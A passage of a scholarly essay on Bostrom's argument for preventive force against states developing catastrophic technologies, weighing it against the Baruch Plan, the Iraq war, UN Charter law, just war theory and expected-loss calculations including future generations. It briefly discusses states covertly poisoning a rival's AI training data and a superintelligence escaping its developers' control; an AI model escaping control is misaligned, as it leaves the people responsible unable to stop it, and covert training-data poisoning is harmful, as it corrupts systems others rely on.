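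An invented example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a country has a 10 per cent chance of being destroyed if it leaves its rival alone, no chance if its first strike succeeds, and a 60 per cent chance if the strike fails. If *q* is the probability of success, striking is safer only when 0.6 × (1 − *q*) is less than 0.1, so *q* must be above about 83 per cent. Bostrom's proviso that the attacker must have "the ability" doesn't remove the difficulty, because a government can only estimate beforehand whether it has the ability, and that estimate often comes from its own generals.

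### Russell, von Neumann and the Baruch Plan

The two thinkers Bostrom named held slightly different views. Russell wanted to use the American monopoly mainly as a threat. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued in speeches, articles and letters that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should be willing to go to war if it refused. He expected Stalin to give way. Bostrom calls him "otherwise a pacifist", which is wrong, since Russell had supported the war against Hitler. Russell was later embarrassed by the episode. In 1953 he dismissed the claim that he had supported a preventive war as a communist invention, but he admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that it was true.

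The evidence about von Neumann is thinner. His best-known remark on the subject is that if others wanted to bomb the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today. It comes from a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which dated the remark to 1950. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, so he was no longer talking about exploiting a monopoly.

The American government tried a legal route first. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, license the rest and send inspectors anywhere. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. Baruch had insisted on adding these sanctions to an earlier American plan. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The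 Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed in the Security Council.

Baruch's sanctions were meant for a country that joined the system and then cheated. They offered no way to deal with a great power that declined to join, as the Soviet Union did. Russell's threat of war would have addressed that case. Together, the Baruch Plan and Russell's threat are very similar to section 9.3, where an inspected system of controls comes first and the coalition then forces the holdouts to join. In both cases the strongest state keeps its own weapons in the meantime, which gives the others good reason to be suspicious.

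American officials did discuss a preventive war and rejected it. NSC-68, a secret policy paper for President Truman in April 1950, warned that an atomic attack alone probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The first reason, doubt about success, is McCluskey's objection, and Bostrom later hoped to overcome the second, democratic reluctance, by preparing public opinion. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested in August 1950 that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, the administration disowned the speech.

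### The Bush doctrine

At West Point, Bush argued that the Cold War strategies of deterrence and containment could fail against terrorists, who have no country to defend, and against dictators who might secretly give them weapons of mass destruction. The National Security Strategy therefore proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat. It argued that the greater the danger, the stronger the case for acting early, even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, and it said the United States would "act preemptively" if necessary.

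Bostrom's reasoning is much the same, though the conditions differ. He also thinks a large enough danger can justify action even if it is distant, fears that a state will pass a weapon to non-state attackers, and considers it reckless to wait for the danger to be demonstrated.

| | Bostrom | National Security Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Existential catastrophe | Attack on the United States or its allies and friends, above all with weapons of mass destruction |
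| Likelihood | High probability if nobody acts | No stated level |
| Target | Any state that develops the technology and refuses controls | Terrorists and hostile "rogue states" |
| Alternatives | All efforts at persuasion must fail first | Force is not the answer to every threat, but there is no duty to exhaust the alternatives |
| Who acts | A powerful state or coalition, for its own and the common interest | The United States, with partners where possible and alone if necessary |
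| Aim | Monitoring and temporary limits | Removal of a specific threat |
| Amount of force | No more than necessary | "Measured" |
| Compensation | Possibly | Not mentioned |

The first row matters most. A terrorist who exploded a nuclear bomb in New York could kill hundreds of thousands of people, but humanity would recover. Bush's doctrine covers that danger and Bostrom's rule doesn't, so Bush's would permit many more wars. Bostrom's rule is broader in one respect, because it would let his coalition attack a friendly democracy that built assemblers and refused to admit inspectors. Such a country would have little to fear from the National Security Strategy.

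People who discussed such ideas online disagreed about Iraq. In September 2002 a participant in *RE: Who's the greater threat?* argued that the United States should attack first if Saddam was likely to have weapons that he or terrorists would use. That December Yudkowsky (2002) accepted that someone could perhaps make a case for a preemptive invasion, but complained that the American government clearly wanted war and was looking for "the slightest excuse". His complaint applies to any list of conditions for war, including Bostrom's, because a government that has already decided to attack will be inclined to find that the conditions hold.

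### What the United States claimed and what it found

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most of them thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it, and possibly within a year if it bought the nuclear material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories and at least 100 tons of chemical agent. He also said it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that most American experts thought were for enriching uranium.

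United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. In its final report, in 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. It found some old chemical shells but no stockpile and no sign that production had resumed. It also concluded that Saddam hoped to start again once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still be armed.

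Bush appointed a commission under the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman to investigate the intelligence agencies' errors. It reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. The story of the mobile factories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had lied to German intelligence. The aluminium tubes were for ordinary rockets. Analysts had assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and when they found little evidence, they tended to take this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how Bush and his officials used those conclusions.

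### Iraq by Bostrom's conditions

The war would not have met Bostrom's main condition even if the intelligence had been right. Chemical shells, anthrax and, some years later, a few nuclear bombs could have killed a great many people, but they would not have threatened humanity's survival. Someone who accepts section 9.3 can therefore consistently oppose the invasion, regardless of what the Iraq Survey Group found.

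The war also wasn't a last resort. Inspectors were in Iraq and making progress when the invasion began. Supporters of the war had a serious argument for not waiting, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors through much of the 1990s and let them back in only when an American attack looked likely, and the troops could not stay in the desert indefinitely. But the Iraq Survey Group's findings suggest that the earlier inspections and sanctions had largely worked. The group also found that the sanctions were breaking down, which was a reason to repair them before going to war.

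The invasion also exceeded the limit on force. The coalition overthrew the government to remove weapons that didn't exist, and more than 100,000 civilians died violently in the years that followed. The invasion even left some dangerous material less secure. When the Iraqi guards fled from the nuclear site at Tuwaitha, looters emptied barrels of uranium compounds to use them for storing water. The harm was limited because the material was nowhere near usable in a bomb, but a similar lapse at a laboratory with a working replicator could be fatal. As for compensation, the United States spent billions of dollars on rebuilding Iraq, but Iraq itself kept paying for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait until 2022.

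The only condition Bush met was public support at home, which Bostrom thought democracies would need. Congress authorised the war in October 2002, and most Americans backed it when it began. But many of them believed claims that turned out to be false, so public support is poor evidence that a war meets the other conditions.

A country's refusal to accept controls wouldn't be enough to show that it had hidden weapons, though Bostrom could reply that his coalition wouldn't have to find any, because the refusal is public. Saddam, for example, was evasive partly because he feared looking weak to Iran, and American analysts took his evasions as proof that he had weapons. A country that turned away nanotechnology inspectors might likewise be protecting military secrets or bluffing a neighbour. Finding out would be harder than it was in Iraq, where inspectors had spent seven years before 1998 and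 knew what sort of plants and materials to look for.

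## Would such an attack be lawful or just?

Bostrom defends the attack on moral grounds and doesn't discuss international law, which would forbid it unless the United Nations Security Council authorised it. Whether the attack would be just is less clear. If all his suppositions were true, even some philosophers who distrust preventive war could accept this attack, but they would also have to accept killing many people who had done nothing wrong.

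### Self-defence under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the 1945 UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), list three exceptions: consent of the country concerned, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51. According to a comment piece in The National (2026), the Charter's drafters wanted to take the right to resort to force away from individual states and give it to the Council.

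Bostrom's proposal would break the rules against both threatening and using force, since it would allow either to make holdouts sign a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat. A government that gave in could therefore renounce the controls as soon as the pressure eased, and the coalition would have no legal grounds to object.

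Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* that many legal scholars take these words literally and reject even preemption. Others allow a state to strike first when an attack is imminent. McMahan thinks nobody seriously doubts that preventive war is illegal, but Dipert does. He points out that Article 51 doesn't say a state may defend itself *only* after an armed attack, and he thinks the great powers left this ambiguous on purpose. But he also thinks preventive war is contrary to the spirit of the Charter, so his argument only slightly weakens the case that it is illegal.

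The usual test of imminence comes from an incident in December 1837, when a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He also required Britain to show that it had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

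Bostrom's coalition could hardly pass this test, because he requires it to try every kind of persuasion first, and months of negotiation would give it time to deliberate. Some lawyers prefer a looser test. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that imminence should depend on several factors, including the likely scale of the attack and whether the victim would get another good chance to prevent it. This would help Bostrom's case on timing, because the last chance to contain assemblers might come years before anyone released a replicator. But Bethlehem was writing about terrorists who are planning attacks. The government in Bostrom's story is not planning one, and whoever eventually releases a replicator may not have thought of doing so yet.

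### A state that trains a dangerous AI

Corn and Jensen asked whether China's development of AI could give the United States a right of self-defence, and concluded that it was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. They were considering AI that would shift the balance of power. A superintelligence could be far more dangerous, but the legal difficulty would be the same, because Article 51 concerns armed attacks and possessing a powerful technology isn't one. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only where the state has accepted the limits.

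A government could fear that a rival will use a superintelligence against it or lose control of one. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* predicts that powerful nations would regard a rival with sole access to superintelligence as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". Frightened governments may well react that way, but calling the threat "imminent" stretches the word to cover a capability, whatever the rival intends to do with it. A loss of control fits the law even worse, because the attacker would be a machine that nobody had ordered to attack, and the government that lost control of it would be among the victims.

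*Article XII* of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nonetheless relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter. It says that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" to stop the development of superintelligence, and it permits them even against countries that never joined the treaty. Its legal case is weakest against those countries, because they have not consented to such attacks and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A member might be said to have consented in advance to an attack on its data centres, although lawyers could dispute whether it could withdraw that consent.

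According to a note on the same article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the threat of force has to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. That is a sensible aim for a treaty, but a leader who believes this isn't preparing an armed attack on anyone.

Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied artificial intelligence and jus ad bellum necessity*, propose changing the law so that a state may act against a latent threat of a grave use of force before it becomes imminent. They call their conclusion "undeniably controversial". Because their rule concerns uses of force, it wouldn't obviously cover an accident. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticizes the law for concentrating on how wars start and how armies fight them, and neglecting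 the peacetime development of military technology. Bostrom's case falls into this gap because few rules govern what a state may develop in a laboratory, although many govern bombing one.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and tries to base it on the human right to life. If courts agreed, a government that let companies train dangerous systems without controls would be breaking the law, which would help define Bostrom's vague phrase "in the absence of sufficient regulation". Other states could then retaliate, for instance by suspending trade agreements, but they still couldn't attack, because the law of countermeasures excludes force.

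Covert sabotage is easier to justify legally. Corn and Jensen thought that "data poisoning", or secretly corrupting the data on which an AI system trains, would probably not count as force. It might still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, but they thought a carefully designed operation could avoid that too. Their argument covers only mild measures. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges, amounted to force, although no government has said so. Software that wrecked a data centre's chips would raise the same problem.

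### Necessity and the Security Council

Bostrom's appeal to necessity has a counterpart in law. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, wrote that a state may plead necessity when breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice had accepted in 1997, in a dispute about dams on the Danube, that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. This seems to fit Bostrom's scenario, and the Commission, like Bostrom, left room for compensation. But the Commission excluded breaches of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. It also refused the plea to any state that had helped to cause the danger, and the country where a leading laboratory built the first assembler would have trouble denying that it had helped.

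The Security Council could make the attack legal. Chapter VII of the Charter lets it act against any "threat to the peace", even if no attack is imminent. In 1992 its members declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction to be such a threat. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. The Council could come very close to what Bostrom wants by issuing a similar order about assemblers or superintelligence, imposing sanctions on a government that disobeyed, and authorising force if sanctions were inadequate.

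The drawback is that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the leading developers of AI are in the first two. The Council will therefore never authorise an attack on American or Chinese data centres, though it might authorise one on a small country's.

In December 2004, a High-level Panel appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted that a state may strike first against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it. For more distant threats, the panel wanted governments to take their evidence to the Security Council. If the Council refused to authorise force, the panel argued, there would "by definition" be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to return to the military option later. The panel thought it too dangerous to let states decide alone, because allowing one state to do so would mean allowing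 all of them.

The panel assumed that if an attack is distant, there is still time to prevent it. This is usually true of armies, but not of Bostrom's scenario. Once plans for the assembler have spread to a hundred laboratories, nobody can recall them, even if the first attack is ten years away. His case shows a flaw in the panel's reasoning, but it does not undermine the panel's worry about what other governments would do with the same permission.

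Legal permission to go to war would not make every target legal. In an analysis of Iran's 2026 attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Just Security notes that the law of armed conflict applies to each strike whether or not the attacker had a right to start the war. Under that law, a data centre with both civilian and military uses may be a legitimate target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage, according to UNIDIR's *Clouds of war*. An army's data centre could meet this standard, but a company's might not if it did no military work and was dangerous only because its AI might escape control.

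### Just cause

The just war tradition, a body of Western thought that goes back to medieval theology, sets moral conditions for going to war, including a just cause, a legitimate authority, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success. Dipert argues that writers have shown these conditions to be sufficient for a just war but have never shown that each is necessary. He notes that the threat of massive nuclear retaliation seems to violate two of them but may have kept the peace.

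Just war theorists have long disagreed about whether a future attack can be a just cause for war. McMahan quotes the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who held in 1539 that only a harm already inflicted could justify war. Dipert replies by citing Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 allowed a preventive war when there was "moral certainty" that the enemy would attack.

Before a state may strike first, Walzer requires a visible intention to injure, preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. Bostrom's holdout meets the last requirement and perhaps part of the second. It doesn't meet the first, because it intends to build a factory, not to attack anyone. Walzer's separate doctrine of "supreme emergency" allows a government even to kill innocent people deliberately, and he applied it to Britain's bombing of German cities when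 Hitler seemed close to winning. But the danger must be both horrifying and close. The danger Bostrom describes is more horrifying than the one Hitler posed, but it may be years away.

In *The Problem with Prevention* (2007), David Rodin rejects preventive war altogether. He argues that good consequences cannot justify it because nobody can predict the effects of a war well enough, and that self-defence cannot justify it because the people under attack have not yet begun a wrongful attack. His first argument is strong against ordinary preventive wars, whose supporters promise a somewhat safer region in 20 years. It would be weaker if not attacking meant near-certain extinction, since almost any outcome of a war would be better.

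David Luban takes a position between these two in *Preventive War* (2004). He fears that a general permission for preventive war would make war routine, but he makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing power to do harm. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, reads him as largely defending the Bush administration's policy. Luban's exception gives Bostrom less support, because a peaceful democracy that builds assemblers and turns away inspectors has the growing power to do harm but none of the other marks of a rogue state.

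Dipert defends some preventive wars by comparing them to self-defence against a neighbour who has attacked a family before, has sworn to do so again, and has just received a mortar that would kill them all at once. The police won't help, and any way of disabling the mortar would probably kill him. Dipert thinks the family may attack first, even though they don't know whether the neighbour will fire tomorrow or next month. By analogy, a nation may attack first if its existence is at risk, an unjustified attack will eventually come, waiting would make defence much harder, and it has strong, objective grounds for believing all this. Dipert's neighbour is malicious, however. To fit Bostrom's case, the neighbour would have to keep the mortar for some innocent purpose and leave it in an unlocked shed.

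### Can imposing a risk forfeit immunity?

If unregulated development is "an act of aggression", as Bostrom claims, the government responsible has lost its immunity from attack, and attacking it would not violate its rights.

McMahan gives the most careful version of this idea. He thinks imminence is mainly evidence that harm is likely, and that a distant threat can be more certain than an attack in progress. In his Paralysis Case, a patient knows that an illness will soon leave him helpless. An old enemy has announced that he will kill the patient when that happens, and has written a detailed plan in a diary. The police believe the enemy, and only one hospital can keep the patient alive. McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy now because the enemy, though he has not attacked, is morally responsible for greatly increasing the patient's risk of being murdered.

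The Future Killer Case supports the opposite conclusion. Doctors find that a five-year-old boy's genes give him more than a 99 per cent chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. McMahan accepts that it may be permissible to lock the boy away for life, as a kind of quarantine. Yet this would wrong him, because he has done nothing to lose his rights. The need to protect others would override those rights, and society would owe him compensation, including the most normal and happy life it could arrange.

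A government that refuses controls is more like the enemy than the boy, because it has made a choice that endangers others and could reverse it. Suppose a man keeps nerve gas in an unlocked cupboard in a block of flats and refuses every request to lock it. His neighbours may surely break in and take it. If he blocks the door with a gun and a leak is very likely, many people would allow the neighbours to use force against him, even though he wishes them no harm. To this extent, Bostrom is right that someone can lose immunity by imposing a grave risk.

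His argument applies less well to a country than to one man, because most of the people an attack would kill have imposed no risk on anyone. McMahan notes that the leaders who plan a war are seldom practical targets, so a preventive attack falls mainly on soldiers who may know nothing of the plan. Some will have left the army before the planned war begins. He finds it plausible that volunteers share responsibility because they enlisted, but he thinks conscripts bear very little. It isn't enough that conscripts would obey an unjust order, because Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most people would.

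At a data centre, engineers who train a system they think might kill everyone are more responsible for the threat than the conscripts at the gate. McMahan's theory would therefore make it easier to justify killing the engineers than the guards. The law of armed conflict generally does the reverse, since it protects civilians and permits attacks on soldiers. McMahan's theory gives no grounds for killing the cleaners, the families next door, or patients whose hospital depends on the same computers.

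Many states also impose grave risks on others. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and an accident or misjudgement could kill hundreds of millions of people in countries that have no say over those weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that one large arsenal adds a one in a thousand chance each year of a war that would kill a billion people. That is a million expected deaths a year, probably more than a few nuclear missiles fired at random would cause. By Bostrom's comparison, the owner of the arsenal would be an aggressor, and so would any government that let its companies train sufficiently dangerous AI, including the American government.

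McMahan makes a similar complaint about the Bush administration's case against Iraq. The case relied on Iraq's weapons, recent wars and hostile rhetoric, and critics replied that the United States had all of these. Nobody in Washington would have accepted that this gave Iraq the right to attack the United States. Defenders of nuclear weapons can say that the arsenals deter war. Bostrom can say that he permits force only against a very probable existential catastrophe, but then the size and probability of the catastrophe justify the attack, not the target's guilt.

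Bostrom's charge of aggression may therefore justify force against the leaders and perhaps the senior engineers. For everyone else he has to rely on necessity, and the attacker would wrong them even if it was right to attack. It would then have a duty to compensate at least the survivors and the families of the dead, whereas Bostrom says only that compensation "may" be appropriate. McMahan thinks that necessity can justify killing innocent people only if the alternative would be disastrous when everyone's interests count equally, and that this burden is very hard to meet in practice. Near-certain extinction would meet it if war could prevent it, but actual governments will seldom have anything like the knowledge that Bostrom gives his readers.

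### Last resort, proportionality and success

Bostrom explicitly makes last resort a condition for using force, but the need to act quickly can weaken that condition. Under the draft *Article XII*, governments are to try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before they use force, but they may skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A race to build superintelligence would probably look time-sensitive throughout.

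Proportionality compares the harm a war does with the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the prevented harm would otherwise have happened. When extinction is at stake, this condition barely restricts anyone. A one in a million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 8,200 expected deaths, so a war that killed 5,000 people to remove that risk would be proportionate, even though the danger almost certainly didn't exist. Bostrom avoids this result by requiring a high probability of catastrophe, so that requirement matters far more than his rule against using more force than necessary.

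An attacker can sometimes keep the number of deaths low. McMahan praises Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor for causing no casualties, although it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. A coalition could limit deaths at a data centre by warning the staff before bombing it, but it couldn't do so at a laboratory whose staff might carry away a working assembler.

The comparison should also include the wars that a precedent would encourage. Shue, developing an argument from the strategist Thomas Schelling, reasons that when states generally don't strike first, each can wait because its rivals are probably waiting too. If striking first becomes acceptable, states have reason to fear one another, and that fear gives each a reason to attack. Shue makes an exception for "predatory" terrorists, who want to kill whatever anyone else does and so can't be provoked into becoming more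 dangerous. The lone psychopath at the end of Bostrom's story belongs to this type, but the coalition would be attacking a government, and governments do respond to threats.

Dipert argues that his computer simulations refute the claim that a general policy of prevention must produce more war. In them, imaginary nations met 500 to 1,000 times, and he compared how well each strategy did and how much destruction it caused overall. The results are of limited use here, because a simulated nation that loses a round can play the next one, but a real nation might not survive a replicator or a nuclear war. Dipert concedes that renouncing first strikes would be wise if every dangerous state could be deterred.

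As for the prospect of success, a raid that set a nuclear programme back five years might reasonably count as a success, but the same delay to an assembler programme would count only if somebody finished a defence in that time or the coalition was prepared to keep raiding.

### Authority and accountability

Medieval writers reserved the decision to go to war for sovereign princes, mainly to rule out private armies. Almost any modern government would meet that requirement. Bostrom's "powerful nation or a coalition of states" would act for "the common interest", though most of the people who share that interest would have no part in the decision.

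In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane accept that preventive force can be justified to protect basic human rights, but only under institutions that hold governments accountable for supporting or opposing it. Under their proposal, a government that wanted to attack would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial investigation afterwards. If the investigators found the attack unjustified, the attackers would face penalties, such as having to compensate the country they had attacked. Governments that had opposed a justified attack would also be held accountable. If the Council was deadlocked, the government seeking to attack could ask a coalition of democracies for approval on the same terms.

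This would improve on Bostrom's proposal. Compensation would no longer depend on the attacker's generosity, and a government that expected an investigation would have a reason not to exaggerate. If states first amended the Charter to allow it, they would also have a lawful way around the veto, but the permanent members would have to ratify the amendment.

An investigation would work less well for existential risks than for ordinary ones. Investigators could find out whether a captured laboratory contained an assembler, but not whether leaving the laboratory alone would have led to extinction. Penalties would also be lopsided, because a coalition that attacked without good reason could be penalized, but if its opponents wrongly prevented a necessary attack, nobody would be left to penalize them.

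The draft *Article XII* contains a simpler version of the same idea. An attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the treaty's Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the Council reports only to the treaty's members, so a country attacked for staying outside the treaty would have no vote on whether the attack was justified.

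## How certain must the danger be, and who may judge it?

The certainty needed to justify an attack depends on how likely the attack is to work and what else it might set off. Bostrom asked for a "high probability" of existential catastrophe but gave no figure. He could leave the threshold open because he had stipulated the facts. A real government would have to estimate the danger from incomplete evidence, and other governments with the same evidence might disagree.

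### The expected-loss test

A comparison of expected losses gives a rough minimum. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody attacks, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent it, *L* the number of lives the catastrophe would cost, and *C* the expected cost of attacking, also in lives. A government should attack only if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

An attack that fails this test would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented. An attack that passes may still be wrong, because the test leaves out the rights of the people the attack would kill.

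Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it (*q* = 0.5), and that the attack carries a 10 per cent risk of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion people. The attack would then cause 100 million deaths on average, ignoring the much smaller number killed in the attack itself. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, attacking would save 4 billion lives on average. The attack therefore passes the test only if *p* is above 100 million divided by 4 billion, or 2.5 per cent.

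That threshold may seem low for starting a war, but less optimistic assumptions raise it considerably. If the attack had only one chance in ten of preventing the catastrophe, *p* would have to exceed 12.5 per cent. The attack could also make catastrophe more likely by frightening other countries into speeding up their own programmes, and then no value of *p* would be high enough.

A government can only estimate *p*, the chance of catastrophe, from the evidence it has, so two governments with different evidence could reach different estimates without either making a mistake.

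### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calculates that at least 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) people could live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. He concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

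Adding these people to the example changes the answer enormously, and it matters a great deal where one adds them.

| Lives counted | Loss in the catastrophe (*L*) | Expected cost of attacking (*C*) | Attack only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 100 million | 2.5 per cent |
| Future people too, but only in *L* | 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 2 in 100 million |
| Future people in both *L* and *C* | 10¹⁶ | 10¹³ | about 0.2 per cent |

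No government could show that a suspicious laboratory's risk of causing a catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million. As Bostrom himself explains, when experts calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a serious mistake in their analysis may be much larger than the chance of disaster they calculated. If analysts clear a laboratory completely, but there is one chance in a thousand that they are badly wrong and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if they are, the risk is one in a million, 50 times the threshold. A government that followed this rule could attack practically any laboratory working on the technology.

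The rule is wrong because it counts the future people who might be lost if the danger is real, but not those who might be lost if the attack led to a nuclear war that ended humanity. The last row of the table assumes a 1 per cent chance that such a war would be an existential catastrophe. The attack then has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the whole future, an expected loss of 10¹³ lives, which makes the threshold 100,000 times higher than before.

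When future people are counted on both sides, their number has little effect on the threshold. The figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that humanity would survive every other danger for a billion years. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, it would last about 10,000 years on average, and at a billion people a century *L* would be only about 10¹¹. That would raise the threshold in the last row from 0.2 to about 0.4 per cent, whereas the threshold in the middle row would rise from 2 in 100 million to 0.2 per cent. With a very large *L* on both sides, the test reduces to whether the attack would remove more existential risk than it created, which is also the maxipok test.

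Vast stakes still favour the attacker somewhat, since they lower the threshold from 2.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The war in the example would kill an eighth of humanity but has only one chance in a hundred of ending it, so it looks less bad to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. If the war had one chance in eight of being an existential catastrophe, the threshold would return to 2.5 per cent. Anyone who relies on the lower figure must therefore be confident that civilisation would recover from a nuclear war. Bostrom wasn't confident of this in 2002, when he noted that its effects on the climate were poorly understood.

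### Häggström's doomsday plotter

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worried about politicians taking such arithmetic literally. In a passage from his 2016 book, quoted in the online discussion *Is Existential Risk a Useless Category?*, he imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström fears that a president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might launch a full nuclear assault and kill everyone in Germany.

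The case for the strike depends entirely on counting people who don't exist yet. The strike would kill the population of Germany, about 82 million people in 2016. A one in a million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives amounts to 10 billion expected deaths, more than a hundred times as many. If the president counted only people then alive, the expected loss would be about 7,400 deaths, and nobody would consider the strike.

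Häggström points out that destroying Germany would raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million. This correction, shown in the last row of the table, is enough to rule out the strike by the president's own reasoning. But Häggström doubts that world leaders can be trusted to see this, and he ultimately rejects the strike on principle, because "there are things that you simply cannot do" whatever the stakes.

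Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review of the book, claims that for Bostrom the decision to bomb Germany would be trivial. That is unfair to him, because one in a million isn't a "high probability" and the strike would break his 2002 rule. Häggström doesn't reject concern for the distant future either. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Häggström complained that the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, keeps citing him as though he did. (Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.)

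Häggström's principle is harder to accept when disaster is likely. If the lunatic had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, most Germans would probably die whatever the president did, and a ban on the strike would do little to protect them. One can read Bostrom's requirement of a high probability as a compromise. It rules out killing on a remote suspicion but lets a government act when it is nearly certain of the danger.

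The review also compares the argument to Pascal's Wager, which holds that one should believe in God, even if he is unlikely to exist, because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that there might be another god who punishes believers. Häggström denied that he was making this kind of argument, partly because he thought no similar reply applied to existential risk. Debunking Denialism answers that anyone can invent as many doomsday plotters as they like. The reviewer is right, at least about attacks. There could also be a plotter in France, or one who will act only if Germany is bombed, and a president who acted on every such possibility would have to keep bombing indefinitely.

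Someone could exploit such a president. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger uses academic writing on how long humanity might survive to try to get money from a man who always maximises expected value. An exile or a foreign intelligence service that wanted a war could use the same method on a government. If the stakes are high enough, the story doesn't have to be likely, so a source even less believable than Curveball would be enough.

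*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) devotes a section to the worry that its argument depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* argues that longtermism doesn't need tiny probabilities because the actual risks are large, and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. Ord's figure is a good reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes, but it gives little support for attacking a state, because it combines every cause and an attacker needs to know how much of the danger comes from one country's programme.

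### False alarms

Suppose intelligence agencies suspect 100 programmes, two of which are actually dangerous. The agencies raise the alarm about 90 per cent of dangerous programmes and only 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, they will raise 1.8 correct alarms about the two dangerous programmes and 4.9 false alarms about the other 98, so only about 27 per cent of their alarms will be real.

If only one programme in a thousand were dangerous, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms from even such a reliable agency would be real, not the 90 per cent or so that one might assume. Harmless programmes are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the alarms.

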